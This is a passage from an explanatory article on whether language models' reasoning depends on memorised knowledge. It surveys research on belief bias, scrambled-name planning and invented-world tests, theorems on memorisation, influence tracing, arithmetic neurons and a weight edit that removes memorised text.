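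When Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, answered immediately, it accepted 97% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 61% of those with unbelievable ones. Its content effect was 0.213. When it wrote out its steps first, it accepted 95% of the believable ones and 92.5% of the unbelievable ones, and the effect fell below 0.02. Writing out the steps also reduced the effect from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B, an older model that Alibaba had not trained to produce long chains of thought.

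Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the error. They found one direction in a model's internal vectors that separates arguments it classifies as valid from those it classifies as invalid, and another that does the same for true and false statements. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the "true" direction could change whether a model classified an argument as valid. When they corrected for the overlap, the content effect shrank and accuracy rose. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises a compatible result from 2025, in which Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas traced a circuit that carries out syllogisms and found that other attention heads contaminate it with beliefs about the world.

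In these cases, what the model has learned about dogs and whales interferes with a logical procedure it already has. Entrants in a 2026 competition on syllogisms tried to prevent this by removing the content before judging the argument. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that reducing each syllogism to its structure cut content effects substantially and kept accuracy high.

Strong models may reason almost as well about unfamiliar things as familiar ones. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of them written with nonsense words. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on the real and nonsense versions of an argument 99% of the time, and its verdicts were almost always correct. Llama 3.3 70B gave matching verdicts 81% of the time and was right about 70% of the arguments.

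Poddar and colleagues also report that 12 of the 14 models had a belief bias, of up to 47 percentage points, but these figures are less reliable than they seem. The paper counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Its totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments on which belief and logic supposedly agree are invalid, while 58 of the 78 on which they supposedly conflict are valid. A model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% on the first set and 26% on the second, an apparent bias of 52 points that has nothing to do with belief. Llama 3.2 3B, which has the largest reported bias, accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its bias may be a general tendency to reject arguments. The near-perfect scores of the best models don't have this problem, because a model can't get both sets right by favouring one answer.

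### Changed rules and scrambled names

Problems longer than a syllogism give a model more opportunity to use practised procedures, which can fail if the rules change. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with an unfamiliar rule. One task was addition in base nine, where 25 plus 36 is 62 instead of 61. The models often managed some of these tasks but did substantially worse than under the usual rules. At the time, this was good evidence that much of their apparent reasoning depended on familiar conditions.

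Several newer tests keep the rules and change the names. They are easier in one respect, because a practised procedure still gives the right answer if the model recognises that it applies. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on planning problems such as moving packages by lorry or restacking blocks. The model is given a formal description of every available action, the starting position and the goal, and must write a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A separate program checks the plan. In a second version of each problem, random strings replace the names of all actions, objects and relations, including words such as "drive" and "truck".

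Each version had 360 problems. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 20 with real names and none with scrambled ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 245 to 231. Among these four, the stronger models lost a smaller share of their successes when the names were scrambled.

Recognising the original puzzles doesn't explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro coped with the missing names, though it may have solved some scrambled problems that way. In its chain of thought, it often identified four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, for example recognising the puzzle game Sokoban from a grid and objects to push. Scrambling lowered its total on those four from 104 to 97, and on the four it never identified from 141 to 134.

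Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably longer chains of thought for the scrambled problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Part of the remaining loss in performance could therefore come from running out of tokens. Some may also come from how models read unfamiliar strings, which they split into several tokens. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) found that ChatGPT reasoned worse with garbled labels than with plain ones such as "r1", even though the plain labels carry no more meaning.

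Misleading names can hurt models' reasoning more than meaningless ones. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to work out the state of a game several steps ahead from its formal rules. Replacing the names made only a mild difference overall across 35 games, but ordinary dictionary words with the wrong meanings hurt performance most and random strings hurt it least. The syllogism about whales is similar, in that a model does better with no associations than with wrong ones.

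A model can also translate an unfamiliar problem into familiar terms. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, a 2026 paper on scrambled planning problems, OpenAI's o4-mini produced working plans for 60% of one set, and for 98% when told to translate the scrambled names back into sensible ones. This result supports both sides, because the model already had the planning skill and needed only a better way to read the problem, but it relied on its knowledge of ordinary situations to find one. A model without such knowledge could not have made the translation.

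### The same world with invented names

The planning problems include all the relevant information. Most questions people ask a model don't, so the model must find some of the facts as well as reason about them. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, introduces a test that separates these two tasks.

Gu and colleagues took about 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and generated more than 6,000 linked pages from them, in two versions. One version uses real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. All dates shift by the same amount. The sentences and links are otherwise the same, so answering a question takes the same steps in both versions, but memorised facts about the real world don't help in the invented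 one. Gu and colleagues call the difference between a model's scores on the two versions its knowledge advantage gap.

In one task, the model answers questions that combine facts from two to four pages. To answer "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?", for example, it has to connect Reynolds to Vancouver and Vancouver to George Vancouver. In the invented world, the question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. The scores in the table, from 0 to 100, measure how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

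| What the model can use | GPT-5-mini, real names | GPT-5-mini, invented names | Gap | Range of gaps, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 15.5 to 21.4 |
| One search before answering | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 to 25.4 |
| Searches between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 to 16.2 |
| Ten pages, including all those needed | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −10.3 to −2.0 |

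The gap in the first row shows only that a model can't recall facts about people who don't exist. The last row is the fairest test of reasoning, because the model has every premise it needs, along with some irrelevant pages. In that row, all four models do better with invented names than with real ones, some slightly and some clearly. Gu and colleagues attribute this to memories that distract models from the text. Scoring might also contribute, since a model that adds "British Columbia" to a correct "Vancouver" could lose marks.

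Between these extremes, familiarity helps a model find the right pages. When GPT-5-mini had only one search, the top five results contained 56% of the needed pages in the real world and 45% in the invented one. The search system relies on a language model, so it may also work better with names that appeared in its training data. When a search misses a page, the model can fill in a real fact from memory, which it can't do for Metronis. Searching again between steps helps because the model can first find Veylan's birthplace and then search for that city by name.

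In the other task, navigation, a model tries to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target 51% of the time with real names and 20% with invented ones. When it could also read each page's text, the figures were 52% and 31%. Across six models, the gap between real and invented names was 15 to 31 points with links alone and 9 to 22 points with the text.

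The real-world advantage remains even when the model can read the pages' text, and the chains of thought show why. On its way to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area, one model noted that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, though it had not yet visited any page that mentioned Belgium. In the invented world, a model has to open a page to find out what country a city is in. In the real world, GPT-5-mini mentioned at least one thing it had not encountered during the task in 48% of its steps when it saw only links, and in 35% when it could also read the text.

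Longer reasoning didn't remove this advantage. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a gap of 17 points with the text, compared with 18 for the version without the extra reasoning. A model can't work out where an invented city is by reasoning for longer. A search tool would probably help more, but the navigation task doesn't provide one.

### Is familiarity a requirement or a shortcut?

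On the problems above, models mostly do well with unfamiliar content when they have every premise and plenty of time to think, which suggests that reasoning doesn't require familiar content. Writing out the steps nearly eliminates the content effect in Qwen3-14B, Gemini 3.1 Pro keeps 94% of its planning successes when meaningful names are removed, and using invented people doesn't lower performance once the pages about them are in the prompt. Familiarity also leads models to wrong answers about whales and roses, as we would expect if they use it as a shortcut that usually works.

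The ordinary planning programs in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison contain no knowledge of lorries or cities, and scrambling the names makes no difference to them. The best of them solved 234 of the 360 problems, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 on the scrambled version. Planning of this kind therefore doesn't require facts about the world. But someone has to state the problem formally first, and turning a manager's complaint about late deliveries into a list of lorries, roads and constraints takes a good deal of knowledge about deliveries. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the minimum knowledge needed to formulate a task the "Well-Formedness Threshold".

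Knowledge that serves as a shortcut can still be necessary in practice. Dendral could in principle have examined all 43 million structures, but when a problem has enough possibilities, a reasoner with limited time needs knowledge that rules most of them out. Dendral used rules about spectra, which apply to many molecules. In navigation, the useful knowledge was often a specific fact, such as Ghent being in Belgium, which a model could look up if it searched for the right thing. A pure reasoner would have to retain the general rules but could look up many of the specific facts, though this would take extra steps.

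The tests provide much less evidence about the broad knowledge that Lenat and Feigenbaum had in mind, because Gu and colleagues deliberately keep it in both worlds. Metrovale is still a city, its university still has students, and its hospital still has doctors. The results are therefore evidence against a need for stored facts about named things, but they do not show how well a model would reason without knowing what universities and hospitals do.

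Inventing a name also makes a model's facts useless for only one question. They remain in its weights, and the model learned to reason from text about real people and places. When it connects Derek Veylan to Metronis, it may be using a procedure it learned from thousands of real biographies and still stores partly in terms of them. Every result above is compatible with Goedecke's suspicion that models get their reasoning technique from worked examples. Testing it requires changing what a model learns from, or removing facts from its weights and checking whether it can still reason when given those facts.

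## Does learning to reason require memorising examples?

Goedecke suspects that a technique depends on its worked examples, which combines two claims. The first is that a model has to memorise individual examples to learn. Theorists have proved this for some tasks. The second is that the trained model still relies on those examples when it reasons. Researchers have tested this by tracing answers back to training documents and examining the neurons that do arithmetic.

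### The price of ignoring rare examples

Deep networks often fit 95 to 100% of their training examples, including mislabelled ones, while getting only 50 to 80% of new examples right. The usual advice in machine learning is to discourage such memorising, because a learner that fits every oddity in its training data may do worse on new cases. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proposed that networks memorise because, when many kinds of example are rare, a learner has to memorise some of the rare examples to be as accurate as it can be.

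His definition of memorising compares a model trained on a full data set with one trained on the same data minus a single example. If the probability of giving that example its correct label falls from 95% to 10% when it is left out, the first model had memorised the label, because it could not have reliably predicted it from the rest of the data.

Suppose a program learns to sort photographs into birds, mammals and other classes, and its training data include one photograph of a kiwi. Kiwis have no visible wings and their feathers look like fur, so photographs of other birds don't help much in classifying them. If the program ignores the kiwi's label, it will probably misclassify later kiwis as well. How much this raises its error rate depends on how often kiwis turn up.

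For examples that are the only one of their kind in the training data, Feldman's bound is:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × m

Here m is the average number of these one-off examples that the trained model gets wrong. The other quantity, τ, is the average future frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once in training. If n is the number of training examples and α is a kind's true frequency, then

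τ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E means the average over all the frequencies a kind might have. The chance of seeing a kind exactly once in n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula gives most weight to the frequencies most likely to produce a single sighting.

If 20,000 of 100,000 training examples are each the only one of their kind, and each of those kinds makes up about 1 in 100,000 future examples, then a learner that gets all 20,000 kinds wrong adds 20,000 × 1/100,000, or 0.20, to its error. Not memorising those examples can therefore raise the error rate by up to 20 percentage points. The increase is smaller if the learner can guess some of the labels. With two equally likely labels, it would guess half of them correctly, and the increase would be 10 points.

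Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

Many of the memorised examples may be useless. Suppose half of the 20,000 one-offs belong to kinds with a frequency of 2 in 100,000, and the other half to kinds that will practically never appear again. Storing the second half gains nothing, but the learner has seen each kind only once and can't tell which will return, so it has to store all 20,000 to avoid the 20-point loss. For the same reason, it may have to memorise some wrong labels. The loss from not memorising is large only when the data have a long tail, meaning that kinds with a frequency of around 1/n together make up a good share of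 all cases.

Experiments on image classifiers are consistent with the theory. In later work with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman identified memorised images in standard data sets and found that removing them from training significantly reduced accuracy on new images. He also points to training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much any one example can affect the model. On photographs of house numbers, a model trained with one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained without it.

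### Storing irrelevant detail

A photograph labelled "kiwi" may also show leaves, shadows and a fence. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that for some tasks a learner can't get close to the best possible accuracy without storing much of this irrelevant detail as well as the label.

In one task that Brown and colleagues studied, the learner has to work out which group an example belongs to. This is like working out which of 1,000 clubs issued a membership card printed with 10,000 black or white squares. Each club fixes the colours of about 300 squares, chosen at random, and fills in the others at random on each card. The learner sees one card from each club and must later name the club that issued a new card. Only the squares a club has fixed help to identify it, but a single card doesn't show which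 they are, so any square the learner discards might be one of them. Brown and colleagues proved that a near-optimal learner must keep a fixed fraction of all the information on the cards, however large the cards are, and most of what it keeps is irrelevant.

Another of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting text. Each source has its own random string of symbols. The learner sees the beginning of the string, cut off at a random point and containing some errors. Later it is given a beginning of the same string that stops at a different point, and it must predict the next symbol. Since that stopping point isn't known in advance, neither is the symbol the learner will need. If the strings are 1,000 bits long and error-free, and the learner sees one example per source, the examples average about 500 bits, and a perfectly accurate learner has to store all of them.

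The learner needs to store less irrelevant detail as it gets more data. Given ten cards from the same club, it could keep only the squares that match on all ten, which would include about 20 of the 9,700 irrelevant squares by chance. This fits Karpathy's hope that better training data would allow smaller models, although a larger training set may also add new kinds of example that appear only once.

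### What the theorems leave open

These proofs concern answers that a learner can't work out from other examples, such as the length of a village footbridge. Sums can be worked out, so even if a data set contained each sum only once, a program that had learned to add would get them all right. Removing any one sum and retraining would make no difference, so by Feldman's definition the program would have memorised none of them. The theorems support the view that long-tail facts must be stored somewhere, which advocates of a pure reasoner already accept. They don't show whether a model needs to remember the lengths of particular bridges to divide one length by another.

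The theorems also allow the information to be stored outside a network's weights. In Brown and colleagues' proof, the "model" is whatever the learner produces for making predictions. They point out that some standard methods keep the training data and compare each new case with it. A small network with a searchable archive would satisfy the bounds as well as a large network. In a closed-book model, the bounds apply to the weights because the information can't be stored anywhere else.

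Brown and colleagues also assume that the different kinds of example are independent of one another, which they call a significant simplification for language. But a method such as division is useful because it applies to problems about bridges, rivers and roads alike. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, it is unclear how far the results extend to more typical data sets.

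The theory is a bigger problem for the idea of a pure reasoner if many reasoning techniques are also rare in the training data. For example, only one document may explain a particular trick for solving an integral. If the model could not work out the trick from anything else, it must learn it from that document or do without it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) also connects the theory to reasoning by arguing that memorised rare examples can help a model deal with new combinations of them.

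Still, a trick for solving integrals is procedural knowledge, which a pure reasoner is supposed to keep. Even some of that knowledge may not need to be in the weights. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports gains from giving models access to 32 million entries taken from worked solutions in mathematics, science and coding. It doesn't measure how many of the entries were useful, or test reasoning models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, which would most need the help.

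### Tracing reasoning back to training documents

If models reason by recalling worked examples, the training documents that most influence an answer should contain that answer or the steps leading to it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this on two Command R models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

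The direct way to measure how much a document matters is to delete it, retrain the model and see how the answer's probability changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. Ruis and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate how training on a document shifts the weights and how that shift changes the probability of the answer. Ranking all the pretraining documents this way for one question would still take about as much computation as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

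Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions were simple ones about two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations. Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that the model solved at least 80% of the time when it wrote out its steps.

Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains the lower factual figure. The sample did contain some mathematical answers. In a partial search of the documents outside the top 500, they found answers to individual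 steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

The documents that ranked highly for mathematics often demonstrated a method. For questions about slopes, they included a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line, and an exam question about the formula. Documents like these were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, even when the numbers differed, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. This looks much more like learning a general method than recalling particular sums.

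However, the sample may have missed the most important documents. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their results would also fit the opposite conclusion, that models reason from documents so rare that few appear in a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were so clearly relevant, and because a model would hardly need rare documents to multiply small numbers. Their reasoning is persuasive for such simple mathematics, but less so for harder problems, where the useful method may be rare.

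The method is also open to some doubt. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. This let them check which sentences the models had learned it from. The examples that influence functions ranked highly were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the fact or pattern. A document about slopes might therefore rank highly because it shares vocabulary or layout with the question. Ruis and colleagues had partly anticipated this by adding questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. The correlations mostly disappeared for those questions, although formatting did explain some of the correlation among the reasoning questions.

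A more convincing test would be to remove every document about slopes, retrain the model and see whether it could still calculate them. Sindlinger and colleagues describe experiments of this kind on grammar. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed all phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data, and the model still learned the pattern from related constructions. Oba and colleagues, however, found that their models learned other patterns from direct examples but not from indirect evidence. A model can sometimes learn a skill without the most obvious examples of it, but not reliably.

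Training on one subject can also improve reasoning in another. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to the data used for further training and found that difficult mathematics and easy code improved reasoning in both subjects.

This evidence fits the weaker claim that models need worked examples during training, but it doesn't show whether the examples remain in the weights. A document would have a high influence score whether the model had learned a general formula from it or had stored its example and still used it. Distinguishing between these two cases requires looking inside the model.

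### What happens when a model memorises wrong answers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) made memorisation easy to identify by putting mistakes in the training data. They trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and replaced 5% of the answers with random wrong ones. A model could produce the correct answers by learning to add, but could reproduce the wrong ones only by memorising them. They mainly analysed the first digit of each answer.

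At first the model gave correct answers even to sums that the training data paired only with wrong answers. By training step 4,000 it was getting nearly all of these sums right. After about step 5,000 it began to give the wrong answers instead. By the end of training it had memorised nearly all of them and could still add new numbers almost perfectly.

The model can't have solved the new sums by looking up stored answers, because the training data had correct answers for only about 38,000 of the 16 million possible sums in the range that Du and colleagues used. The model learned to add before it memorised the exceptions. Du and colleagues note that the order isn't always the same. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples long before it gets new ones right.

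The addition model still did the addition when it gave a memorised wrong answer. Du and colleagues converted its internal vectors into predictions at each layer. Just before the final layer, the prediction matched the correct sum about half the time and the memorised answer about 10% of the time. In the final layer, the prediction was almost always the memorised answer.

Du and colleagues found out how this happens by comparing individual neurons before and after the model memorised the mistakes. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data wrongly gave the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before the model memorised this answer, the neuron's activity for that sum was 2.07. Afterwards it was 0.18, though the neuron's overall pattern barely changed. When the researchers restored the earlier activity of neurons in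 the higher layers, the memorised answers largely disappeared and accuracy on new sums rose to 100%.

In a second task, the model learned facts about invented people, such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. It then had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Some of the training answers were again wrong. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the person in the middle, such as Drew, from the model's vectors, it became worse at giving the memorised wrong answers, even though a model could memorise them without identifying that person. Its performance fell less on these than on new questions.

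In these models, memorised examples depended on the mechanisms for reasoning. Goedecke worries that reasoning also depends on memorised examples. The addition experiment gives some reason to think that a model can lose memorised examples and keep the skill, but it only partly answers him. The memorised sums were mistakes that contradicted the rule, so the skill could hardly have depended on them. He is concerned about the correct examples that taught the rule, which Du and colleagues didn't try to remove. Their models were also tiny, had no pretraining on ordinary text and didn't write out their steps.

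Because of this overlap, Du and colleagues warn that attempts to reduce memorisation might harm reasoning. When researchers edited models' weights to remove memorised text, the models became worse at arithmetic.

### Arithmetic as a collection of narrow rules

In larger models trained on ordinary text, reasoning itself may be closer to memory than the word suggests. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce "158" in one step rather than digit by digit.

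Nikankin and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible by replacing a neuron's activity with its activity on a different problem and measuring how much the answer changed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to explain most of its performance. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even.

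Each rule is too weak to give the answer alone, but several together can. If one neuron makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely, another does the same for answers ending in 8, and a third for answers between 140 and 165, then 158 is the only answer that all three make more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons that implemented one type of rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the rule, and by less on other problems.

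Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. One rule applies to subtractions with results from 150 to 180. It covers about 26,000 subtractions of numbers up to 1,000, so storing it is very different from storing 26,000 worked examples. This counts against the idea that arithmetic depends on particular remembered sums. But the rules are narrow, and the researchers describe them as memorised. The models also get some problems wrong, which a proper subtraction algorithm would not.

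Karpathy wants his core to keep the network's algorithms. If a skill consists of hundreds of narrow rules, it takes up more room than a single compact method would, and removing memorised material might also remove some of the rules. But none of these rules is a fact about the world, so a model could keep them all and know nothing about bridges or kings.

Other researchers describe the mechanism differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models solve such problems digit by digit. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found that models represent numbers partly as combinations of repeating waves, which Nikankin and colleagues regard as one part of the larger collection. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the idea of narrow rules to comparing quantities.

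Even if models calculate using narrow rules, they may choose which calculation to do in a more general way. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes work by Cheng and colleagues in which models solving word problems first formed an abstract representation of the operation and then carried it out. The representation was the same for different wordings of a problem. Identifying the operation in this way is closer to what a pure reasoner needs, since a calculator can do the subtraction once the model has worked out that it should subtract.

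Nikankin and colleagues caution that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently. Their results also concern answers produced in one step. A model that writes out a long addition column by column needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, so how much arithmetic a model has to memorise depends partly on how much of its working it writes down.

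## Can facts be removed from a model without harming its reasoning?

Du and colleagues knew which sums their small models had memorised because they had planted wrong answers in the training data. Nobody has a list of what a language model trained on trillions of tokens has memorised. To remove facts from such a model, an engineer needs a way to tell from the weights which parts the model uses for a single passage and which it uses for many.

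In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, proposed a way to edit a trained model so that it stops reciting memorised text. They then tested which other abilities the edited model had lost.

### Finding the weights that few examples use

A model is trained to reduce its loss, which measures the error in its predictions. Changing the weights of a trained model usually raises the loss, and curvature measures how steeply it rises. The curvature depends on the direction of the change, meaning the particular combination of changes to many weights at once. The loss rises steeply in some directions and barely changes in others.

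When a model has memorised a passage word for word, its loss on that passage rises steeply along some directions in weight space, because even a small change in the weights can make it recite the passage incorrectly. Earlier researchers had therefore linked memorised examples to high curvature. Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over many passages and found the opposite pattern, with memorisation linked to low curvature.

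Suppose there are 1,000 passages. The weights that handle English grammar help with all of them, so their curvature might be 1 on every passage and 1 on average. Weights that only help the model recite one passage might have a curvature of 50 on that passage and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.05. On average, these weights look twenty times flatter than the grammar weights, although one passage depends on them heavily.

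Nobody can compute the full curvature of a model with billions of weights, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation that treats one weight matrix at a time. It splits the matrix W into components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

Each vⱼ is a pattern that can enter the matrix, each uᵢ is a pattern that can come out, and Cᵢⱼ is how strongly the weights turn vⱼ into uᵢ. A component's curvature is roughly λᵢ × μⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strongly the incoming pattern appears across a sample of text and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to the outgoing one. A component has high curvature if its input is common and its output matters to the prediction.

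Merullo and colleagues estimated these quantities from about 20 million tokens. They ranked the components, kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two matrices in the feed-forward part of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model with public training data. They chose the layers and the threshold by trying different settings on passages they knew the model had memorised, but the edit itself doesn't require a list of things to forget.

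The procedure sorts components by how widely the model uses them, not by whether they store facts, so it might keep a very common fact and remove a rare trick for solving integrals.

### What the edited model could still do

Merullo and colleagues collected training passages that the model could recite, meaning that it produced the next 48 tokens exactly when given the first 64. The edited model could recite only 3.4% of them, though it could still complete 16.1% of a separate set of famous quotations. Given the start of the witches' chant in *Macbeth*, it repeated "toil and trouble" and never reached the line about the fire and the cauldron, but it could still continue the opening of the US Constitution.

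The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84. A perplexity of 19 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely ones.

The table gives one example test for each kind of ability and the share of the original score that the edited model kept across the tests of that kind.

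| Ability | Example | Before | After | Share kept, all tests of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | TriviaQA, with a Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | GSM8K, school word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66–74% |
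| Verbatim recitation | Training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3–16% |

The two TriviaQA rows are encouraging for anyone who wants a model to look things up. Before the edit, the model did no better with the Wikipedia page than without it. After the edit, the page raised its score by about 7 percentage points, recovering roughly half of what the edit had cut from the score.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of fact, ordered by how often the two things each fact connects appear together in training text. This order is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% from its starting level, while accuracy on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers changed by only a few points. This is close to the loss Karpathy wants, with common knowledge mostly intact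 and esoteric knowledge gone.

Merullo and colleagues also edited an image classifier that they had trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Before the edit, it gave the memorised label for 81.6% of those pictures. Afterwards it did so for 3.5%, and it gave the correct label, which it had never seen for them, for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. As in Du and colleagues' addition experiment, the model had kept the general skill despite memorising wrong answers. Memorisation was harming its performance, as Karpathy suspects it does in language models, but these memorised labels were false. Removing true memories gave the language model no comparable overall gain.

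### How much reasoning was there to lose?

OLMo-2 7B scored close to chance on some of the reasoning tests before the edit, so those tests show little about whether the edit spared its reasoning. In one, several people swap objects and the model has to work out who ends up with what. It scored 34.8% with three objects, 20.4% with five and 15.2% with seven, which is about what guessing would give, and the edit changed these scores by at most 2.4 points. On a test of formal fallacies with two possible answers, the model started at 54%.

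One of the more informative results comes from a test that describes a chain of people who each say whether the one before is lying, and asks whether the last person tells the truth. The task takes several steps, and the original model was good at it, scoring 82.4%. It scored 82.8% after the edit, so the edit did no measurable harm.

The gains are less impressive than they look. The edited model got 12 more true-or-false expressions right out of 250. Merullo and colleagues print one of these, "False or not (True) and False", as an example of improved reasoning. The original model miscopied the "and" as an "or" and answered "True". The edited model kept the "and" and correctly answered "False", but along the way it wrongly concluded that "False or not (True)" is true, an error that didn't affect the answer.

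These tests belong to a set of 27 called BIG-Bench Hard, on which the average score fell only from 49.9% to 47.5%. Three tests, all of which require keeping track of numbers, account for most of the drop. Scores fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects in a list, from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic, and from 70.8% to 62.4% on judging whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start. Every other score changed by less than 5 points.

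Merullo and colleagues give an example from GSM8K that shows how narrow the damage can be. The problem asks how many sheep Seattle, Charleston and Toulouse have together if Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both worked out, in identical words, that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, and then wrote 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the correct total, 260, but the edited model answered 220. Not all of the edited model's solutions were this close to the original's.

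So removing these components harms arithmetic as well as memory, as one might expect if models calculate with the many narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. Merullo and colleagues note that the components they removed might hold memorised sums, rules that apply to few problems, or a precise general method that the model seldom uses, and their results don't show which. Losing arithmetic may not matter much for a pure reasoner, since it could use a calculator.

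The edited model is also far from a pure reasoner, since it still answers about two-thirds of TriviaQA questions from memory. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased anything completely, and they expect that memorised text might resurface with further training. The edit also saves no computation, because the matrices stay the same size. They leave for later work the question of whether a smaller model could specialise in reasoning from the start. Other designs avoid the need for removal by storing facts separately.

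The experiment shows that a model can lose a good part of its factual recall, especially of rare facts, and keep nearly all of its non-numerical reasoning. This is evidence against the strongest form of Goedecke's suspicion, that reasoning relies at run time on the same stored detail as recall. But the edit removed only the components the model used least. Reasoning may still depend on common facts, or on examples so widely useful that they look like general rules, because the edit kept those.

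### Is there a switch between remembering and reasoning?

In Merullo and colleagues' results, abilities lie along a gradual scale from logic to recitation. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a sharper division, using the vectors a model computes as it reads a question rather than its weights.

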